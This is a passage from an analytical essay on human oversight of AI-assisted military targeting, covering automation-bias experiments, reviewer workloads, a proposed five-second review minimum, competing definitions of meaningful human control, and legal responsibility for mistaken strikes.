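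Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. That probably goes too far, because Aegis supplied the altitude, speed and codes, but the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. They misread correct data rather than overruling a correct recommendation. The large screens in front of the captain did not help, because they did not show altitude, and the inquiry recommended improving the displays.

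The case is good evidence that human judgement can be the weakest part of a system, and it counts against assuming that more human involvement always makes an attack safer. It doesn't show that running Aegis automatically would have prevented the attack, because that would have depended on the rules its operators had set for unidentified aircraft approaching the ship.

### What experiments have measured

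Accidents show how supervision fails but not how often, because nobody investigates the days when a crew correctly ignored a false alarm. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tried to measure reliance on advice directly by surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used details such as the wings and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to answer. In eight of the nine conditions, a supposed teammate then made a suggestion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI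 or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its suggestion was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds that included a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it more than novices or experts do. Describing the AI as tested raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by 3.5. People who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

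Switching answers is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because half of the possible suggestions were correct and following those was sensible. A better measure is whether the switches improved the answers. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the switches prompted by the AI improved the answer for those who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew most.

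In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

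Training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish this because it didn't assign training at random. The cadets also took part three years later, belonged to a single institution and were much better at the task, answering 77 per cent correctly in practice against 52 per cent. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but not for every other trait that distinguishes people who choose a military career. The cadets were also not yet serving officers, and wrong answers had no consequences for them. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, which suggests that armies have done little to test the human supervision they rely on.

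The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds and civilians in about 45 per cent, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. These figures look doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, would produce about 520 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The paper counts 516, so its total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected good advice. The estimates for accepting wrong advice may also be too low, because the total may include people whose own wrong answer matched the AI's and who therefore had nothing to switch to.

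Cadets paid attention to displayed confidence. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the teammate was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while civilians responded little to the description (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Heeding such a label is sensible if it is true, but here it was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it could not help the cadets choose which suggestions to follow. Neither experiment attached a probability to each recommendation, as many targeting screens would.

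Neither study tested explanations either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti conclude that the most effective designs make people verify an output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The legal justifications drafted by software in Maven could have this effect.

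### How many reviewers, and how many missed errors?

The number of reviewers a headquarters needs on duty equals the number of targets per hour multiplied by the hours each review takes. The Pentagon's figure of 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran campaign comes to about 21 an hour. The table assumes a steady pace, one reviewer per target and no breaks. Its last column assumes reviewers reviewed the same list during the 30 days before the campaign.

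| Review time per target | Reviewers on duty, if all reviews took place in the 96 hours | Reviewers on duty, if spread over the previous 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 10 minutes | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 hour | 21 | 3 |
| 4 hours | 83 | 11 |

The pace of the campaign doesn't prove that reviews were hasty, because a large headquarters could find 21 reviewers, or 42 for two 12-hour shifts. The time available for each review depended on how many people commanders assigned. If Central Command's team for assessing danger to civilians had reviewed every target, its original ten members, all on duty at once, would have had 29 minutes per target. The one member who remained would have had less than three.

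Reviewing targets in advance reduces the workload, but it works only for targets that don't move. A mobile launcher has to be found on the day, and even a building's use can change between the review and the strike.

The share of recommendations that are wrong but still approved equals the machine's error rate multiplied by the chance that the reviewer misses an error. Suppose 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the rate Israeli officers alleged for Lavender. If reviewers miss 8.3 per cent of errors, as the cadets did, they wrongly approve 0.83 per cent of all recommendations, or about 17 in a list of 2,000. If they miss 18.2 per cent, as the civilians did, they wrongly approve about 36. If they miss half the errors, they wrongly approve 100, and if they approve everything, 200.

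Real reviewers probably miss more errors than the cadets did. The cadets had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, and they could check it against a picture. A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation first and relies on the same database as the AI may have no way of noticing that a compound has become a school.

When reviewers reject sound recommendations, the number of approved errors stays the same, but they make up a larger share of approved targets. If 10 per cent of recommended targets are wrong and the reviewer misses half of them, 5.3 per cent of approved targets are wrong when the reviewer accepts every sound recommendation. The figure rises to 6.5 per cent when the reviewer rejects a fifth of the sound ones.

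The two factors are also linked. Suppose engineers cut the error rate from 10 to 2 per cent, and reviewers relax in response, missing 90 per cent of errors instead of 20. The share of outputs that are wrong but still approved falls only from 2 to 1.8 per cent.

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Three people who each miss half the errors would together miss one in eight if their judgements were independent. But three people looking at the same false track may all accept it as real, as the operators at the two Patriot batteries and the command centre did.

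### Would a five-second minimum help?

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a mandatory five-second wait between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, so that people have at least a moment to think. In a longer paper, ARI asks Congress to write this into law. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defences that cannot wait would be exempt, such as those that destroy an incoming rocket milliseconds before it hits a tank.

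The number comes mostly from studies of drivers who take back control of automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds cannot build even a minimal understanding of the traffic, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. But a person reviewing a target, unlike a driver watching the road, may need facts that are not in view. ARI also cites research in which ten-second delays in position updates made it harder to tell friend from enemy, and treats ten seconds as the longest useful wait. But the problem in that research was outdated positions, which someone who thinks for ten seconds while the display keeps updating does not face.

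ARI also relies on the Tornado case, where it says the operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the target and hitting it. Hawley says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, while the British inquiry says they had about one minute. They may be counting from different moments. If the inquiry is right, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired.

Even several minutes may not be enough to catch a mistake. The captain of the Vincennes had more than three minutes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile. According to the investigation described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the responsible officer did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, although a voice on the radio had said "Stop shooting at us."

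ARI accepts that a legal minimum of five seconds for review guarantees nothing, and calls it a precondition for judgement. As a precondition, it is reasonable for weapons that would otherwise fire almost instantly. It would achieve very little for ranked target lists, because one reviewer spending five seconds on each target could approve 2,000 in under three hours. Commanders might also treat the minimum as the normal review time.

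The main objection comes from missile defence, where waiting for a person to decide can get people killed. Hawley criticises Patriot, but he thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm human operators. In 2003 Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and according to the Defense Science Board none caused damage or deaths. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force let Patriot units fire only with its specific permission. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm, but a single missile hitting a crowded barracks could have killed many more people than both shootdowns did.

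ARI's exemption for incoming munitions is meant to meet this objection, but it works only if the machine has classified the target correctly. The crew's screen showed the Tornado as an incoming missile, so the rule would probably have exempted the engagement that ARI uses to justify it.

What a crew could learn by waiting is a better guide to whether it should wait. The crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have recognized its mistake within the minute as the aircraft's flight path changed, whereas a few more seconds of watching a real ballistic missile would mostly have confirmed that it was coming. The number of friendly aircraft nearby also matters. The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's largely automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks but unsuited to Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. It recommended giving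 operators more control. Commanders could switch between largely automatic operation and greater operator control as conditions change, provided that each crew knows what is flying nearby. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked that information because it was still waiting for the equipment that would have provided it.

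## What is meaningful human control?

Campaigners, many governments and some military lawyers use "meaningful human control" as the test of whether an attack counts as a person's decision, but they have never agreed on a definition. They mostly disagree about how far in advance a person can decide on an attack, and how little they can know about the target when they decide, for the attack to still count as their decision.

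### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36. British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds. It added that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be legal if the system properly assessed the legal principles.

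The promise and the doctrine are compatible if "human control" means very little. In June 2013 a minister told the House of Commons that when defensive weapons run automatically, "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). Article 36 had already rejected this answer. Every autonomous weapon that anyone envisages has a person setting some of its parameters, so a test that required only this would exclude none of them.

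The group asked for control over each individual attack. Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested an object as a target, the mission's aims and the likely effects. A person would have to start the attack with a positive action, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome.

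States took up the phrase in May 2014, at the first expert meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion and others said it needed more work. The paper also notes that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left unclear what they wanted to control. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), for example, applies the phrase to the selection and engagement of targets. A general who can switch a weapon off controls it in one sense, but may have no say over any particular attack.

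Support for meaningful human control has grown, but its definition remains unsettled. In September 2025, 42 states backed it in a joint statement, according to a 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that states agree that people must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but not on what the control should consist of.

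It is easier to say what "meaningful" was meant to exclude than what it requires. Article 36 (2016) argued that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not substantively control the attack. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a hypothetical person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. This person is in the loop and takes a positive action, but knows nothing about the targets.

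A person can rely on a machine for information and still have meaningful control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range sees it only through sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre consider this meaningful control because the pilot also knows the weapon, the potential targets and the overall situation, and uses that knowledge to judge whether to fire.

### Conditions that an investigator could check

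Horowitz and Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compared what advocates were asking for with how soldiers already controlled weapons. They concluded that control is meaningful when people make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, when they have enough information to ensure the attack is lawful, and when the weapon has been tested and its users properly trained. CNAS (2015) told the CCW that these points described existing weapons, and took no position on whether states should adopt the standard.

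An investigator could check most of this from test reports, training records and a copy of what was on the operator's screen. The condition about information is harder to apply, because Horowitz and Scharre qualify it with "given what they know" about the target, the weapon and the context. The American staff who prepared the strike on the school in Minab apparently believed it was a military site, because their database listed it as one. They may pass if the test is whether the attack would have been lawful on the facts as they believed them, but they fail if it is whether they had the information they needed, because satellite pictures showed a playground there. The stricter reading makes more sense, because otherwise an uninformed decision could count as informed on the basis of a false database entry.

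The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, proposed a much more demanding version in 2014. A commander would need "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", the ability to react to any change since the attack was planned, time to deliberate, and a way to call the attack off quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked perfect, real-time awareness of the target since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can recall a rock after throwing it. An ordinary artillery shell would fail ICRAC's test, which is a serious defect if the standard is meant to identify what is new about autonomy.

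The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, puts more weight on the circumstances in which people use a weapon. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) summarises the elements of control that the Red Cross listed in 2017: predictability, supervision with the ability to intervene, an operator who understands the weapon and its surroundings, and restrictions on the weapon's tasks, targets, setting, running time and movement. In 2020 the Red Cross and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) grouped such measures under three headings. People can limit the weapon, for example by restricting it to one type of target for half an hour. They can limit the setting, for example by keeping civilians out of the area. They can also supervise the weapon and step in. The right combination depends on the circumstances. For example, an anti-missile gun on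 a ship in mid-ocean needs less supervision than the same gun in a busy port.

Limits on a weapon's area and duration of operation have the advantage that outsiders can measure them. Article 36 says these limits matter because, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is more likely to meet something its commander did not anticipate. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes using time, geography and "discernment" to judge whether a weapon meets the standard.

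### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the most developed philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start from a theory in the free will debate by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to help a stranger in the street but still be unable to leave the house, so the process fails to respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which a commander acts, and ask whether that whole process responds to reasons and is the commander's own.

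The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It also covers what the system would have done if the facts had been different, so a good record is not enough to meet it. Suppose a commander relies on software to detect children near a target. The software would have to report children if they were there and none if they were not, and the attack would have to change accordingly. No real system manages this every time, so somebody has to decide how reliable it must be.

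Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the condition with a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It classified new pictures very well, but it did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognises tanks by some feature of the places where they usually park would have the same defect, and a high score on a test range would not reveal it.

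The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. That person need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system ought to check beforehand that it will let them do what they should. If its designers made that check impossible, responsibility shifts to them. The condition is meant to prevent cases where a machine causes harm and nobody is responsible.

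It is less clear whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may follow the reasons of a designer or legislator instead of those of its operator, and that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes later work that separates immediate reasons, such as the intention to brake now, from the wider aims behind them. A system can follow the immediate reason and still fail to serve the wider aim. The paper also reports an argument that the reasons that matter are the ones people ought to act on, not the ones they actually act on. On this view, if a commander wanted to kill surrendering soldiers and the drones did so, the drones would not be under meaningful control, even though they had followed the commander's wishes.

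Researchers have started to turn the conditions for meaningful human control, which may sound too abstract for an arms inspector, into measurements. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for instance, combines what drivers of partly automated cars report about their control with measures of their behaviour. A military test could place tractors, burnt-out tanks and surrendering crews in front of a drone and record whether its behaviour changes.

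### Control spread across many people

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues that people in the debate are wrong to look for control in the last person to act before the weapon fires. Modern armed forces spread a targeting decision across a process with many participants. In a planned air strike, analysts identify the target, specialists match a weapon to it and estimate the damage, lawyers review the plan and a commander approves it, all before the pilot takes off. Horowitz and Scharre describe the same arrangement and note that the pilot may have had no part in selecting the target and may locate it entirely through sensors. If investigators asked only whether the pilot had enough information to judge the attack, they might conclude that an ordinary air strike lacks human control. Ekelhof's view is that they should ask what each participant contributed and whether their decisions together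 amounted to control.

This describes military practice accurately, but it could also let a commander approve a large operation because of its overall expected results, even if single attacks within it were unlawful. Article 36 therefore insists that people exercise control at the tactical level, where individual attacks happen. The group bases this on international humanitarian law, which gives certain duties, such as verifying the target and cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful, to the people who plan or decide on "an attack". An attack can include several strikes on several objects. But if a drone could hunt for targets across a province for a week and its owners called the whole week one attack, a single judgement at the start would replace hundreds. The two views are compatible as long as somebody in the process considers each attack in its actual circumstances.

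DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants to extend the standard beyond weapons to the software that finds and proposes targets. At an Army exercise in 2020, a ground station called TITAN combined data from many sensors, a program called Prometheus recognised threats in the data and produced coordinates, and another called FIRESTORM matched the coordinates with weapons. Together they did much of the work between noticing a target and firing at it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover any of the three because they are not weapons.

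DiNapoli proposes that control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. People can do this by designing and testing the system, taking part in its operation, or supervising it. Less involvement at one stage requires more at another. He compares this to a father walking in a park with his own child and a neighbour's. The father can rely on his own child to stop at the road, because he has taught her to, but he may have to hold the other child's hand.

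Unlike ICRAC and the Red Cross, DiNapoli does not require that a person be able to intervene. He accepts that C-RAM, an Army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, can be under meaningful human control even in fully automatic mode, because engineers have put their judgement into its code. This is close to the minister's 2013 answer. If good design can make up for having no one involved at the time of the attack, a thoroughly tested drone might count as being under meaningful human control while hunting for targets over any area.

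The word "understand" does most to prevent this. DiNapoli imagines an analyst who carefully words a request to an AI system for ten priority targets. If the developers do not understand how the system generates its list, he considers her control an illusion. But he allows that extensive testing can provide understanding without an explanation of the inner workings, just as Kepler understood how the planets move decades before Newton explained why. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model ranks targets, so whether Claude's rankings in Maven meet this standard would depend on how thoroughly the Pentagon tested Claude on that task in conditions like those of the war.

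### What the rival phrases would permit

A decision made before launch can satisfy the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The standard would therefore permit a commander to launch a weapon that selects its own targets and has no radio link, provided the commander had good reason to think the weapon suited the setting.

Article 36's version of meaningful human control would permit less than the American phrase does. A weapon could strike several objects within one limited attack, but a person would have to make a new judgement before it began another. Horowitz and Scharre's version has no such rule and would allow almost everything the American phrase allows. DiNapoli thinks that the United States already applies something like meaningful human control in practice, and that the country rejects the term partly because it takes "control" to mean physically operating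 a weapon. He is probably right that how much the two phrases differ depends largely on whose account of control one chooses.

Drafts from the CCW talks use a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this compromise, a weapon could choose among targets by itself where people could set tight limits and expected no civilians, while people would have to control it more closely in a city. Because the compromise adds "control" to the American phrase, a sensible decision at launch would not be enough if nothing restricted the weapon afterwards. But a timer that shuts the weapon down after ten minutes might count as control, and the compromise leaves open who decides what a context requires.

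Under Britain's 2022 policy, weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" are unacceptable, according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*. "Involvement" is a weaker term than "control" because almost any contribution could count as involvement. However, The Cove quotes British doctrine as promising meaningful human control through such involvement, so the two terms overlap even within one government.

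The differences matter most when allies fight together. The Cove's article describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by a partner's AI system. The commander asks a legal officer whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies. Australia had not published an answer. The article points out that all the allied phrases rest on the same law but imply different procedures, training and records.

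### May the drones hunt the scattered tanks?

In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. These accounts don't easily settle whether the commander's decision still covers attacks on single tanks, which is a separate question from how the Pentagon would classify the swarm.

Suppose ten tanks are driving along an open road towards a bridge. If they left the road at 20 kilometres an hour, ten minutes later each could be anywhere within 3.3 kilometres of where it turned off, a circle of about 35 square kilometres. After 20 minutes the circle would cover about 140 square kilometres. Doubling the time quadruples the area, and the added ground may contain a village, a burnt-out wreck or a friendly tank that the commander never considered.

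Just Security suggests that hunting for single tanks would arguably break the link to the human judgment behind the original target. The commander approved an attack on a group in a recently observed place. But tanks commonly scatter under attack, so a competent commander should have expected it, and an army may normally attack enemy tanks wherever they are. Scattering mainly changes who or what is near the tanks, and how sure anyone can be that a shape under a tree is one of the ten.

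The verdicts in the table are inferences from each account, because apart from Just Security none of the sources discusses this case.

| Account or phrase | What decides the case | May the drones hunt? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Whether single tanks across a wider area are still one attack | No, unless a person makes a new decision |
| ICRAC | Whether the commander can see the new situation and abort | Only with live pictures and a working link |
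| Horowitz and Scharre | Whether the commander foresaw the scattering, knew the area and had a swarm tested for this task | Yes, if so, even without a link |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Whether the drones would spare a tractor or a surrendering crew, and whether somebody responsible understood how they search | Only if tests show that they would |
| Red Cross and SIPRI | Whether the limits on targets, time and area still hold, with civilians absent and a supervisor watching | Yes within the limits; no once tanks enter a village |
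| Ekelhof | Whether the planning process covered the wider area | Yes, if planners assessed it |
| DiNapoli | Whether an operator gets prompt feedback and can redirect the swarm | Probably yes |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Whether the decision to launch suited the setting | Probably yes in open country |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Whether the limits suit the place the tanks have fled to | Yes in an empty desert; near homes, only under closer control |

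DiNapoli's answer requires the least supervision. He says that someone supervising a drone swarm need not follow each drone, as long as they learn quickly when some act against their intent and can correct the rest. The correction would come too late for anyone those drones had already hit by mistake.

If the radio link works, much of the disagreement disappears. An operator can look at what the drones have found and decide again, which satisfies Article 36 and takes perhaps a minute. If the link is jammed, Article 36 would have the drones break off, while Horowitz and Scharre could let them continue. A commander could narrow this difference by deciding before launch when the drones may continue. The order might allow attacks on single tanks within two kilometres of the road for ten minutes, forbid any attack within 500 metres of a building, and otherwise require the drones to return. Some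 tanks would escape, but somebody would have considered that the tanks might scatter and what ground they might cross, instead of letting the drones apply an order meant for a different situation.

### Is the standard too vague, too strict or empty?

The answers in the table vary, which supports the complaint that the standard is vague. Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a clear definition it could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that only appears to settle a problem. Article 36 replies that any other adjective, including "appropriate", would leave the same question open, and that it chose "meaningful" to start a negotiation about the details. UNIDIR adds that the law of war already contains undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". DiNapoli compares the standard to the "reasonable person" in the law of negligence, which courts apply without a precise definition.

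That comparison is only partly reassuring. Courts have made the "reasonable person" standard fairly definite by deciding thousands of cases in public. Armed forces test weapons and review strikes mostly in secret, so years of practice might leave "meaningful" as unclear as it is now. Agreed limits on time, area and target type would do more to clarify it than choosing a better adjective would.

Another objection is that the standard could forbid weapons that kill fewer civilians. Suppose drones that choose their own targets hit the wrong object in two out of 100 attacks, and drones that wait for approval do so in five, because people and vehicles move during the delay. A rule requiring approval would then cause three extra mistakes per 100 attacks. Horowitz and Scharre consider any definition impractical if it bans accepted weapons, including ones that make civilian casualties less likely.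 At least 30 countries already defend ships, vehicles and bases with systems that can fire without a person approving each shot.

Their own account avoids most of this problem, since it requires an informed decision to use the weapon but not approval of each target. Defenders of stricter versions can also question the error rates. A rate measured on a test range may not hold in a village with conditions the testers didn't foresee. A weapon that makes fewer errors on average than human crews can also cause a worse disaster, because a hundred drones running the same faulty program may all make the same mistake before anyone can stop them, whereas a hundred crews would probably make different ones.

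DiNapoli replies on moral grounds, imagining an autonomous Reaper drone that follows a group of enemy fighters and fires lawfully in a fairly quiet street, killing several civilians, when waiting one more block would have spared them all. Although a person might have waited, the example is a better argument for careful orders than for a human presence, because a programmer could have instructed the drone to wait and a tired crew might have fired. DiNapoli also holds that people must take part in war so that one side recognises the humanity of the other. Anyone who accepts this will want human control even if it reduces accuracy somewhat. If the only concern is the number of civilians killed, human control is desirable where it lowers that number, and the evidence on supervision suggests that it often won't unless supervisors have time and independent information.

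That evidence also supports the criticism that human approval can be a formality. A former C-RAM operator quoted by DiNapoli says the human just presses the button authorising the weapon to track and destroy the projectile, and that this is close to the limit of what people can react to. Critics expect the same of AI targeting in general because they think nobody will have the time or ability to assess the data independently of the machine. DiNapoli answers that a person can control a system without repeating its work, as a conductor directs an orchestra without playing every instrument.

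The comparison helps the critics more than he intends, because a conductor can hear a wrong note. An officer looking at a ranked list can't detect an error that way without information from outside the software, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the area. To show that its approvals are meaningful, an army could put known errors in the list during exercises and publish how many its reviewers caught.

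## Who is responsible when a machine-assisted attack goes wrong?

If reviewers miss an error and civilians die, a court may convict someone, an army may discipline someone, or a state may owe compensation even if no one is guilty. Software makes convictions harder to obtain, mostly because it divides responsibility for a bad decision among many people who each made a small mistake.

### The duties of people who plan attacks

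International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places three main duties on anyone who plans or decides on an attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, sets them out most fully. The United States has not joined the treaty, but lawyers widely regard these duties as customary law that binds every state.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A school that used to be a barracks therefore doesn't qualify. If attackers doubt whether a school is being used for military purposes, they must presume it isn't.

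Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The commander in the launcher strike would have to weigh the shelling of a town against the lives of a family in the farmhouse, and the law provides no formula for comparing the two. Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available, so a bad result doesn't prove a violation.

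Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and cancelling the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A crew facing an incoming missile may have seconds, while planners considering a fixed building may have weeks. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike on the school in Minab, says it is hard to see how planners met the duty to verify when unclassified satellite images showed that the building was a school. It treats the failure to verify as a violation separate from the attack.

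### Must a person make these judgements?

Many lawyers think a person must make the judgements the law requires before an attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which these lawyers take to mean people. They also argue that weighing the danger to a family against the value of destroying a launcher is a moral judgement that somebody must be able to explain and defend. The UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make such complex assessments, as Anews reported in November 2026.

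Others reply that the law regulates results and leaves the choice of means open. Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, has long argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. If a munition distinguishes launchers from lorries better than a crew does, the duty to reduce civilian harm might even favour using it. The Pentagon's law of war manual states that the rules bind people, not weapons, so a weapon need not make legal judgements as long as its user does.

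Both sides can accept that people hold the duties, so the dispute is again about how early people can carry them out. A Harpy crew can judge before launch that anything emitting a certain radar signal is military. Proportionality is harder to judge in advance because it depends on who is nearby when the weapon strikes. A rule such as the 500-metre limit around buildings suggested for the scattered tanks turns a moral judgement into a distance that a drone can measure, but it would forbid almost every strike in a city.

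The duty to cancel an attack also poses a problem for the results-based view. The duty applies when it "becomes apparent" that a target is civilian, so an army could avoid it by not watching. The treaty's broader requirement of "constant care" for civilians probably rules this out, at least where watching is practical.

### The responsibility gap

Operators and manufacturers have traditionally been held responsible for what their machines do because they could predict it. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that the makers and operators of machines that learn can't, in principle, predict how those machines will behave, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas can't close.

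The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to weapons in a paper also called *Killer Robots*, six years before the campaign paper of that name. His argument has five premises:

1. A war is just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin.
2. It is unfair to hold people responsible for actions they could not control.
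3. Programmers do not control a sufficiently autonomous weapon, especially one that learns from experience.
4. The commander who launches it does not control it either, because it chooses its own targets.
5. The weapon cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer in the relevant way.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical. He imagines an aircraft that knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He compares it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for adults to control but is too immature to bear full responsibility.

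Sparrow's argument does not cover most current weapons, which he likens to artillery. A commander who fires a shell accepts the risk that it will land in the wrong place. Sparrow also grants that requiring human approval avoids the problem for a while, though he expects speed and jamming to push armies to abandon that requirement. But he thinks a version of the problem arises when a pilot relies on an AI to identify a target, which makes his argument relevant to systems such as Maven.

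In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness because the person volunteers. But volunteering for blame would not support a criminal conviction, because courts punish people for what they did and knew.

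The weakest premise is that lack of control excuses people. A zookeeper who releases a tiger in a park is responsible for the attacks precisely because he can't control whom it attacks. Similarly, the less predictable a weapon is, the stronger the case against whoever launched it near civilians. A narrower gap in responsibility remains when engineers tested a weapon honestly, a commander used it in a suitable place, and it failed in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Sparrow accepts that war involves some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but his objection would still apply to a weapon that regularly caused them.

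### When a mistake becomes a crime

Attacking a civilian building by mistake can break the law without being a war crime. According to Just Security, the Minab strike was a violation on its face because the school was not a military objective. The United States, however, holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is military is enough. A war crimes conviction also requires a guilty state of mind, which under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally means intent and knowledge. Relying on an outdated database entry falls well short of that, according to Just Security.

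The UN fact-finding mission relied on recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Gulf News reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. According to The Straits Times, it found that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The approach has a precedent in the 2003 conviction of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. In that case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly but not negligently.

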